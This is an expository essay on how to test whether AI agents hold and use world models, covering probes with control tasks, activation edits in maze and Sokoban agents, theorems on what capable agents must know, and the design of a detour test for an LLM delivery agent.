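Suppose a model has learned to make trips in the small town, and a probe is trained to predict from its activations whether the current junction has an exit to the east. Junctions A, B, C and D have one, while E and G don't. If the probe scores perfectly, the model could be representing exits, or its activations might contain only a label for each junction, and the probe could have learned which of the six labels go with an exit to the east.

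*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a remedy called a control task. In the town, the experimenter would label each junction "yes" or "no" by coin flip and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned the coin flips, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If it scores 100% on both, its selectivity is zero, and the real score is no evidence that the model represents exits.

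Hewitt and Liang tested probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word one of 45 labels at random and used that same label wherever the word appeared.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
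| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly anything. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

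Control tasks also have a weakness. To memorise a random label for each word, a probe must first recognise the word from the activations, so low selectivity may mean only that words are easy to recognise. For example, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probing method looked like the worst in the comparison by selectivity, while its other tests suggested the opposite.

The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state transplanted from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the right answer. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For a navigation agent, the equivalent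 would be to shuffle labels among moments equally far into a trip.

Even a selective probe can't replace a causal intervention, such as the disc edits in Othello-GPT, as evidence that the model uses the information.

### One agent, both kinds of test

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran perturbation tests and probes on the same LLM agent, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, some empty and some with mazes. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the model reasoned briefly before choosing a move. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest.

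The researchers reflected, rotated or transposed each of 300 grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to the agent's accuracy or success rate. These results provide little evidence about replanning, because the agent saw each new grid before it set out, and the old route still works if it is reversed or transformed in the same way as the grid. The test could also miss a bias. If the agent were worse at moving left than right, and starts and goals were in random places, reflecting the grids would help it on some and hurt it on others, leaving the average about the same.

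Adding a useless object had a clearer effect. In some grids, the agent needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key on 17% of trips. Fewer than 3% of its moves were wrong, but 75% of those went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. That figure should be compared with how often the agent takes the same route without a key there, which may not be 50%.

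Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt could also be responsible, because it explained keys and doors at length and stressed that the agent must get the key before opening a door. Testing the agent with a prompt that lists the key only as a harmless object would help separate the two explanations.

The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a cell's coordinates whether the cell contained a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. Applying the probe to every cell gives a decoded map. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units got about 70% of cells right. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. It usually found the agent and the goal but also gave their labels to several surrounding cells, and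 it often missed walls.

The study reports no control task for this probe, and its 70% score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The example grids in the prompts have walls along every edge. On an empty 11 × 11 grid like this, guessing "wall" for the edge cells and "open" for the rest gets 119 of 121 cells right without using any activations. The probe probably scored lower because its training gave extra weight to the rare agent and goal cells.

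Its estimates of position are better evidence. Even on 15 × 15 grids, its best guesses for the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average. Always guessing the centre would be about 6.5 steps off on average if the goal could be anywhere in an empty grid of that size.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The share ranged from 37% in mazes to 88% in grids with few walls. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

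However, if the agent were acting on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does. In fact it predicts them slightly worse, with 82.5% of moves right on the decoded map and about 87% on the real grid. The study also gives the reverse measure, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the real grid. Combining the figures gives a rough count for every 1,000 moves:

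| Grid | Right only on the decoded map | Right only on the real grid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 13 | 86 |
| 15 × 15 | 128 | 131 |

A real map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right, so we can't credit the decoded map with the 57.9% without knowing how many wrong moves such a map explains. The decoded map did beat the real grid when a move counted as right if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as right, so this comparison needs the same control.

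Finally, the researchers copied activations from the model's run on one 7 × 7 grid into its run on another. The two grids in each pair differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They tried three layers, one at a time, and four places in the text. The move never changed in 456 attempts. Copying the activations at all layers at once could change it, but doing this for the text of the grid amounts to showing the model the other grid, and doing it just before the answer amounts to giving it the other answer. Neither kind of change shows that the model uses the map the probe found.

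The failure of the single-layer edits isn't conclusive either. The grid stays in the prompt, so later layers can get it again from unedited activations. For a similar reason, researchers had to repeat their edit at successive layers in Othello-GPT. The agent might use the map at the end of the prompt to choose its moves, or the map might be a by-product of reading the grid.

### Edits that changed the route

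Edits worked better in a simpler setting. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained small models to read a list of the connections in a maze and write out the only route from start to goal. To find out how the models stored the connections, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number will stand for one thing. Researchers have to decide what to look for before they train a probe, but with a sparse autoencoder they can work out what the numbers stand for after training.

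In one of the two models the researchers studied, a single number represented each connection in the maze. When they switched on the number for a connection that didn't exist, the model could draw a route through the wall. This is a shortcut test that changes the model's activations instead of the written maze. Removing a connection in the same way worked less often.

The other model used two numbers for each connection, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues think earlier attempts to edit such models with linear probes failed because moving the activations in the probe's direction changed both numbers at once. So a failed edit may only mean that researchers moved the activations in the wrong direction.

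In this second model, switching on a connection in the activations worked in 35% of cases. When the researchers wrote extra connections into the prompt instead, the model failed, because it couldn't handle lists longer than those in its training. In a test of behaviour alone, this failure would have looked like evidence against the model's map, although the model could sometimes use an extra connection added to its activations.

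In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues edited an agent's plan instead of a map. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can easily get a box stuck. It has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will step onto it and from which direction it will next do so. Another predicts whether a box will leave the square and in which direction the next one will go.

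The same kinds of probe did far worse when trained on the board itself. This addresses the worry that a probe might work out the route on its own, since a probe that could do so from the agent's activations should also be able to do it from the board. The decoded plans also improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it was still searching.

The edits were tested on two sets of 200 levels, each with 25 designs in eight orientations. In one set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Each edit added the probes' own vectors to the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with an arrow. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box along the long route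 in 56% to 81%. With random vectors of similar size, it walked the long route in 28% to 34% of levels and pushed a box along it in 4% to 32%. Because random edits also sometimes send the agent along the long route, only the excess over their rates is evidence that it follows the decoded plan.

Bush and colleagues also show levels in which walls appear and disappear while the agent is playing, and the agent's decoded plan adapts. These levels combine a perturbation test and a probe in a single run, but they are presented as examples, without a success rate.

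In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) edited how 11 open-weight language models represented relations between people described in a prompt. One prompt might describe Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol, and another might describe Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the activations at the first mention of Beth with those at the first mention of Eve. If a model stores "has mother Daisy" as a property of Eve, it should then name Daisy as Eve's mother. The models instead put Eve in Beth's place, as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, which suggests that they store the places in a family separately from the names that fill them.

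The researchers used a second edit to test how the models work out longer relations. They moved the activations for the second relation between two prompts that differed only in the first relation. If the models had already combined the two relations while reading, the transplanted activations should have carried over the result from their original prompt. Usually, the models instead combined the first relation of one prompt with the second relation of the other, as though they had stored the links separately and joined them only when asked a question. The map searcher uses its list of streets in the same way. On some family-tree questions, though, the answers shifted towards the transplanted result.

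Qin and colleagues even planted a false memory that worked in only one direction. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother, and no single family tree fits both answers. A map drawn from this model's answers would look incoherent, even though only a few stored associations are at fault.

### Maps that models build but don't use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a case where a map could be read from a model's activations but contributed little to its behaviour. They arranged unrelated words on a grid or a line, then gave the model the sequence of words visited on a long walk through them. As the walk went on, the activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until distances between activations roughly matched distances on the grid.

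The models then had to use the layout. The prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked for the partner of a new word. The open-weight models tested got about 40% right on a 4 × 4 grid and mostly did worse on other layouts. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right, so difficulty with the rule can't explain all the failures. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if researchers can read it but it plays no causal part in the model's response.

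They also found that the activations for the same words matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. The map was therefore weaker where the model had to use it, and a probe trained only on the walk would not have shown this. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

A model can start using an inert map when the context changes. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 worked demonstrations before the same kind of question. Each demonstration had its own walk and arrangement of words. The models' answers improved, but probe scores for the layout of the final walk hardly changed. The map had moved to a different part of the activations, and a probe trained with demonstrations often failed without them. Erasing the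 map also did more damage, relative to erasing random directions, when there were demonstrations. So the models used the map more when they had demonstrations.

### Fine-tuning on a new task

A third kind of evidence comes from teaching a model something new about the same world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called an inductive bias probe, which doesn't read activations despite its name. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another from few examples.

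In the small town, the experimenters would give each junction a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a few trips labelled by where they end. Suppose the trip A, B, D, E has the label 1. If the model generalises by junction, it should also give a 1 to the trip A, B, C, G, E. The experimenters repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two scores, where m(x) is the fine-tuned model's answer for trip *x*:

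R-IB = P[ m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end in the same state ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end in different states ]

R-IB measures whether the model treats inputs that lead to the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it tells different states apart. A model that always answers 1 gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. One that generalised perfectly by junction would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of about 0.5, because two junctions have the same random label half the time.

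Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force of gravity at each point. Under Newton's law, this force falls with the square of the distance. The model predicted the forces poorly, and when a program searched for formulas to fit its predictions, it found nonsensical laws that differed from one set of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned separate rules of thumb rather than a general law.

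In Othello, the tested models tended to generalise from the set of legal next moves rather than from the board. This is compatible with the successful edits of Othello-GPT, because a model can use an internal board to find the legal moves and still learn new tasks more easily from the moves than from the board.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit failure to how the model received its data. The original experiment had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with an unrelated random code, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

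Liu and colleagues gave their models continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make them more stable. Models that could look back over a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. Models that could see only the last few positions developed representations of force. The original test had therefore found a real weakness in one model, but the weakness came from how that model was set up, not from a general limit of transformers. Fitting an ellipse is also a good way to predict orbits, so a model that fails a test for Newton's law may still have a world model.

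### Four combinations of results

An agent can pass or fail a perturbation test, and a probe may or may not find a map in the same agent. Each of the four combinations has several possible explanations.

| Perturbation test | Probe | Explanations that remain | Experiments that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | succeeds | the agent uses the map; it copes by a simpler rule and the map is idle | edit the map but not the surroundings, and see whether the route changes to match |
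| passes | fails | the probe can't read the map in that form or place; the agent looks at its surroundings afresh at each step; a simple rule is enough | try other layers and kinds of probe; hide the surroundings after the first look; make a change that defeats the rule |
| fails | succeeds | the probe worked out the answer itself; the map is idle; the agent uses the map but loses its position, can't update the map or is too far from its training | run a control task; edit the map on ordinary trips; supply the position, announce the change or train on similar trips |
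| fails | fails | the agent has no map; it has one that the probe can't read and the test doesn't bring out; it misunderstood the task | run the probe on a system known to contain a map; use a matched control; give the agent an explicit map |

If an agent passes both, researchers can run a simple version of the decisive experiment in the small town. They leave every street open but edit the agent's activations so that the street between C and G appears closed. An agent that uses its map should turn north at B, while a greedy walker that has a map but doesn't use it would go straight on along the high street. The maze edits by Spies and colleagues come close to this, but they mostly opened connections, and opening one worked better than closing one.

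The GPT-OSS-20B agent shows how much the second combination can depend on the choice of probe. It passed the rotations and reflections, but a linear probe alone would have suggested that it had almost no map. Hiding the grid would test whether it needs a map. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking on grids covered in fog, which cleared permanently around the agent as it moved. Both models backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. But fog also forces an agent to explore, so a cleaner test would show the whole grid once and then remove it.

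The third combination has the most varied causes. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi model often failed to track its position even though its map was good. One of the maze models couldn't handle a longer prompt, and the models given a walk through a grid of words made little use of the layout until they were also given demonstrations. Researchers could tell these cases apart only by supplying what they thought was missing and checking whether behaviour improved.

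The taxi models trained on shortest paths are the closest example of failing both the detour test and the probe, but even their probe result depends on which probe is used, since a trained classifier could identify the current intersection from their activations most of the time. For language models, a useful next step is to put an explicit map in the prompt. If the agent then copes with the change, it can plan with a map but had not built one it could use. If it still fails, the missing map can't be the only problem.

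## What must an agent contain if it copes with every change?

A stricter detour test rules out one more way of passing without a map, but experiments alone can't settle whether enough such tests would leave a map as the only explanation. Several theorems address this question by showing what an agent must know if it succeeds on every task in some very large family.

The best-known early attempt at an answer is the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). As Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025), its proof shows only that a controller that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, which could be the same response every time. This is much weaker than the common reading of the theorem, that a good controller must have a model of whatever it controls.

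### Coping with announced changes

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved a stronger result: if an agent chooses nearly as well as possible after every one of a large set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what there. These changes, called interventions, alter from outside how some part of the environment gets its value, for example by forcing it to rain or by moving an object. Choosing nearly as well as possible means having low regret, which is the difference between the best possible average payoff and the agent's own.

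Suppose that rain floods the street between C and G in the small town 80% of the time, and that the street never floods in dry weather. An agent at A must commit to a route before seeing the weather. The high street is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is flooded, and the back street is always worth 0.6. The experimenter makes it rain with probability *q* and tells the agent what *q* is.

The high street is worth 1 − 0.8q on average, so the best agent takes it while *q* is below 0.5 and switches to the back street above that. An observer who knows the payoffs, but not how often rain floods the street, can work out that frequency from the switch. If *x* is the chance of a flood when it rains, then 1 − 0.5x = 0.6 at the switch, so *x* is 0.8. The observer can check the figure for dry weather similarly, by keeping the weather dry and closing the street by hand some of the time. The proof repeats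 this kind of step, working back from the payoff to its causes, then to their causes.

An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. If its regret never exceeds 0.04, it may switch anywhere between *q* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.55, which puts *x* between 0.73 and 0.89. In general, if δ is the largest regret, P the true probability of some value *v* given its direct causes, and P′ the recovered one, then

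E[payoff of the best policy] − E[payoff of the agent's policy] ≤ δ

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ is 0 when δ is 0 and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered model. The result also excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average.

The recovered model is causal, so it represents more than which events tend to occur together. If the town puts up a warning sign whenever the street floods, an agent could do well in ordinary conditions by treating the sign as the cause of the closure. But if it heard that someone had stolen the sign during a flood, it would wrongly expect the street to be open.

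In this theorem, the agent always receives a description of what has changed. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a blog post on the proof, objects that this is unnatural because real agents have to learn about changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied in a comment that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder. An agent that can cope without the description could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

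The reply is logically sound, but it applies to fewer agents than it seems to. Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best policy for the changed environment. With the street between C and G closed, the map searcher walks five blocks if someone tells it in advance and seven if it has to find the barrier itself. An agent that discovers changes by running into them will usually have some regret, however good its map is, and the more regret it has, the less the theorem can recover. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that aren't told about changes. They see only their own history, so whatever they know about the current environment has to be in their memory.

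The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent's decision affects its payoff but not its environment. This excludes most navigation, because each step changes where the agent is. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

### Reaching many goals in an unchanged world

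Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers an agent whose goals change while its environment stays the same. If the agent can achieve a wide enough variety of multi-step goals, an observer can work out the probability of each outcome of each action just by giving the agent goals and watching its first move.

To see how, suppose that a level crossing on the street between C and G is sometimes closed. When an agent tries to go east from C, it reaches G 70% of the time and otherwise stays at C. The agent starts at B, and the experimenter gives it an either-or goal:

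- go east first, then make five attempts at the crossing, of which at most *k* succeed; or
- go west first, then make five attempts at the crossing, of which more than *k* succeed.

There is no time limit, so the agent loses nothing by walking back from the west. It also can't influence how the attempts turn out. Its first move is the only decision that matters, and it amounts to a guess about whether the crossing will succeed.

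| *k* | Chance that at most *k* succeed | Chance that more than *k* succeed | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | west |
| 1 | 3.1% | 96.9% | west |
| 2 | 16.3% | 83.7% | west |
| 3 | 47.2% | 52.8% | west |
| 4 | 83.2% | 16.8% | east |

The best agent first goes east at *k* = 4. The method subtracts a half from *k* and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 3.5/5, or 0.7. This matches the true value exactly only by luck, because any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87 would produce the same switch. More attempts would narrow the range.

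The theorem allows for agents that sometimes fail. The failure rate δ now means that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With a failure rate of 0.2, an agent could go east at *k* = 3, since 47.2% is more than 80% of 52.8%, and the estimate would drop to 0.5. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Five attempts make a depth of 11: one for the first move, and two for each attempt (go east from C, then get the required outcome). If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

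|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth *n* | Attempts | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

At depth 11, the recovered value could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, which is too imprecise to be much of a model. At depth 101, the range narrows to 0.43 to 0.57. The last row shows that we can recover some information even from an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate, if its goals are long enough.

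The method can miss rare events. For a crossing that opens once in a hundred attempts, the error can be as large as about 0.015 at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1. That is more than the probability of 0.01, so the agent need not know that the crossing ever opens. The error bound is zero for anything that always or never happens, because an agent that pursued an impossible outcome would have no chance of success, and no failure rate below 1 allows that. In a town where every move has a certain result, an agent that meets the standard must therefore represent every street correctly.

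Goals that the agent must achieve with its next move reveal none of these probabilities. To reach G from C in one move, the agent only needs to know that east is the best direction. It would choose east whether that worked 70% of the time or 1% of the time, as long as the other directions were no better. Richens and colleagues prove this by considering worlds in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The longer goals avoid the problem because the first move is only a bet on whether one particular move will succeed or fail, so the agent has to compare those two chances.

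They tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 random steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents that had learned from only 500 steps, the error stayed between 0.155 and 0.171. Presumably most of the error that remained at great depth came from what the agents had learned. The agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the method can work even when the guarantee doesn't apply. But these agents were designed to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover such a model but doesn't show that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

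### Random choices, poor eyesight and partial knowledge

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions.

Random choices make the recovered model less accurate. With 50 attempts, a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest error rises from 0.07 to 0.12. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every either-or choice would have at least half of the best possible chance of success, but its choices would contain no information about its model.

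The extension to partial observation is surprising, because it holds even if every place looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. Without a time limit, it can also wander at random until it has made enough attempts at the crossing. It only needs to know which bet is better. If the goals referred to what the agent sees, an agent for whom everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. So the extension gives little reason to think that an agent with partial observation must have a model of the states it can't observe.

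*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects to the assumption that an agent is good at everything. It proves that an imperfect agent that chooses its moves from only its current state and goal will exceed any fixed failure rate once the goals are deep enough. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which requires the failure rate to hold only up to a chosen depth, but it means that deeper goals may not reduce the error. If an agent's failure rate is 0.1 at depth 11 but 0.99 at depth 101, the largest error for a probability of 0.5 rises from 0.24 to 0.71.

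Their alternative is to certify one outcome of one action at a time. The experimenter asks the agent to bet on exactly *r* successes or exactly *r* + 1, and checks whether its choices are good enough for that particular move. If they are, the error after *N* attempts is at most

1 / [2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With the same probability and failure rate as before, the error after 50 attempts is at most about 0.04. The second term doesn't shrink with more attempts, so the bound never falls below 0.03. The check also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it. An experimenter can therefore use the check to audit an agent in a simulator, but not to learn about an unknown world from the agent.

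In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified places, and a pen and a sheet of paper at places that had failed certification. The agent went to the key and then the door by nearly the best route, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. An agent like this would fail a test of the whole maze even though it knows parts of it well.

### A recoverable map and a stored one

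Suppose an agent has a table with the best first move for every either-or goal about the level crossing. It stores no probability for the crossing and no list of streets. The method still returns 0.7, because it uses only the agent's answers, and the table contains the right ones.

The blog post argues that the 2024 theorem "isn't a structural theorem" and that the term "world model" is misleading, because an outsider's ability to reconstruct a model doesn't show that the agent consults one. Economists can similarly infer from a person's bets how much they value each outcome, even if the person never calculated those values. The reconstructed model also depends on which variables the outsider chooses. Questioning a doctor about salt intake and blood pressure would yield a different model than questioning them about diet and life expectancy.

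Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use". They also see advantages in inferring the world model from the agent's choices alone. The method needs no access to activations, and it avoids using a trained probe, with which it can be unclear whether the world model was in the agent or in the probe. If we assume only that the agent does well by its own beliefs, rather than in the real world, the method recovers those beliefs, including any mistakes.

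An agent that can achieve every goal is unlikely to rely on a table of answers. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no memory could hold a separate answer for each. The agent has to work out its answers from something more compact, though not necessarily a list of streets. But an experimenter can only try a tiny share of the goals, and a table might be enough for those.

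Some newer work makes claims about the agent's memory instead of its choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if an agent has low average regret on suitable families of prediction bets, its memory must differ between situations in which clearly different bets are best. This comes closer to describing what is inside the agent, but a memory that differs between situations may still not record how they connect.

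### From the theorems to a detour test

Actual detour tests fall far short of the conditions of these theorems. Suppose an experimenter tests the trip from A to G under every possible closure in the small town, announcing each one at the start. An agent can pass by memorising two routes and taking the back street if either B–C or C–G is closed, and the high street otherwise. It will reach G whenever a route is open. To show that the agent has only memorised these routes, the experimenter has to vary the start and the goal as well. Six junctions give 30 trips, and closing each of the six streets in turn gives 180 combinations, though some of them are impossible. The 2024 theorem requires still more, since its changes include closures with every possible probability.

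The 2025 method is impractical for a map the size of Manhattan. An experimenter would have to ask about every combination of an intersection, a direction and a possible next intersection. With 4,580 intersections and eight directions, that is about 168 million questions, even if each needs only one attempt.

An agent with a single goal needs to know far less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns about a world from seeing the best policy for one fixed reward. If every possible world is equally likely at first, the answer is *n* log *m* bits, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. Six states and four actions give 6 × log₂ 4, or 12 bits. That is just enough for a signpost at each of six junctions, pointing in one of four directions. The signposts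 work until someone closes a street, but they contain no information about which way to go instead.

The two theorems also concern different abilities. The searcher with the printed map can reach any goal while the streets are open, so it can meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem, and its map is recoverable, but it still gets stuck at the first barrier. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For example, if the warning sign and the flood always appear together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. It needs that knowledge only when someone interferes with one of them.

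Finally, the theorems only let us infer knowledge from success. An agent with a good model can still fall short of the required success rate because it plans badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, and a probe might then find a model that their method misses. Lu and colleagues likewise make no claim about the moves that fail their check, because poor behaviour there could come from bad planning or a bad model. So we can't use either theorem to determine whether the taxi models' failures under detours came from a bad map.

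## How should such a test be built and scored for an LLM agent?

No experimenter can run the huge families of tasks that the theorems require, so a practical detour test has to aim at a narrower claim. In an invented example, a language model drives a delivery van through simulated towns of about 30 junctions. The prompt gives the position of every junction, all the streets and the customer's address. The agent writes down its route, then moves the van one junction at a time. After each move, it sees which exits from the new junction are open. The agent makes each of 100 deliveries twice, once in an unchanged town and once, in a fresh session, in a town where a street on its route closes.

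### Stating the claim and choosing the change

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to define exactly what they will measure before they start, and to measure each part separately. "The agent has a world model" is too vague, because almost any result could seem to support it. A better claim for the delivery test is that the agent uses the list of streets to find another way when a street on its planned route turns out to be closed. This claim doesn't cover whether the agent could learn a town without a list.

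The change must make rival strategies act differently, as the greedy walker and the map searcher did only when the street between C and G closed. Such streets are hard to find by eye on a map with 30 junctions. The experimenter can write the route replayer, the greedy walker and the map searcher as short programs, run them on every closure, and keep the closures after which the searcher's next move differs from the moves of the other two.

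This also provides a second score, the agent's first move after it sees the closure. An agent can wander and still arrive, but the strategies lead to different first moves. If three exits are open, a random guess is right a third of the time, so this score needs many deliveries and a comparison with guessing.

### Checking that the task can still be solved

A closure can cut the customer off or leave only routes that exceed the move limit. A shortest-path search on the changed town finds both problems. The search should start from the junction where the agent discovers the closure, since the agent has already used some moves by then.

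Arghal and colleagues ended each trip after 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, to filter out runs in which the agent was going back and forth. In a detour test, that limit could make success impossible. The shortest route from A to G in the small town is three blocks, so the limit would be 4.5. With the street between C and G closed, even the map searcher needs seven blocks, because it doesn't learn of the closure until it reaches C. If the limit were based on the five-block route of someone who already knew about the closure, it would be 7.5 blocks, which allows no wrong turns. A more sensible limit for the delivery test would be twice the distance a perfect driver would need without knowing about the closure in advance.

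The model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, also limits the test. Each move adds to the transcript, and a detour adds moves and usually more reasoning. If the agent's software discards the oldest text when space runs out, the agent may lose the list of streets while it still needs it. Running the longest detours first will show whether this happens.

Tasks with software tools are harder to check. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu and colleagues built each task from a graph of tools and listed every valid sequence of calls before turning the task into an ordinary request. Xu and colleagues altered existing tasks and had a language model check that each one still had the same goal and at least one solution. Their method is easier to apply to realistic work, but the checking model can be wrong.

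Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend writing a program that solves each task. They also suggest checking a trial run for odd results. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it, and seven had flaws in how they judged success.

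One of the ten, OSWorld, tests agents that operate a computer. Some of its tasks used live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks, lowering one agent's score on that part by 28 percentage points. To avoid such unintended perturbations, the delivery simulator should run from a fixed copy and start afresh for every trip.

### Deciding when the agent finds out

The experimenter can announce the closure if the claim is about planning alone, but if the claim includes noticing a problem, the agent has to discover the closure itself, as in the delivery test. Running both versions on the same towns gives a rough estimate of how much having to discover the closure hurts performance.

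The experimenter could also warn the agent that streets may close, without saying which ones. Warrier and colleagues do something similar in WorldTest, where they tell the agent what type of task is coming but not what will change. Such a warning is fair to an agent that would otherwise assume the street list must be right, but it also encourages the agent to look for problems, so it should appear in every version of the task, including the unchanged one. Zhu and colleagues used their warning only in the runs with faults, so we can't tell from their results whether it also harms performance in runs without faults, as a warning did in one of the tests with imperfect guides.

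Once the agent has committed to a written route, the simulator reads it and closes a street on it at least three moves ahead. Agents will choose different routes, so the experimenter should choose the street by the same rule for every agent rather than close the same street each time. One agent may still get a longer detour than another, so the experimenter should compare each agent's trip with the shortest detour available to it.

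Asking for a written route may also affect the result, by improving the agent's planning or by making it less likely to abandon that route. A smaller set of trips without this request would show whether it does. For those trips, the simulator can close a street on the route the agent took in the unchanged town.

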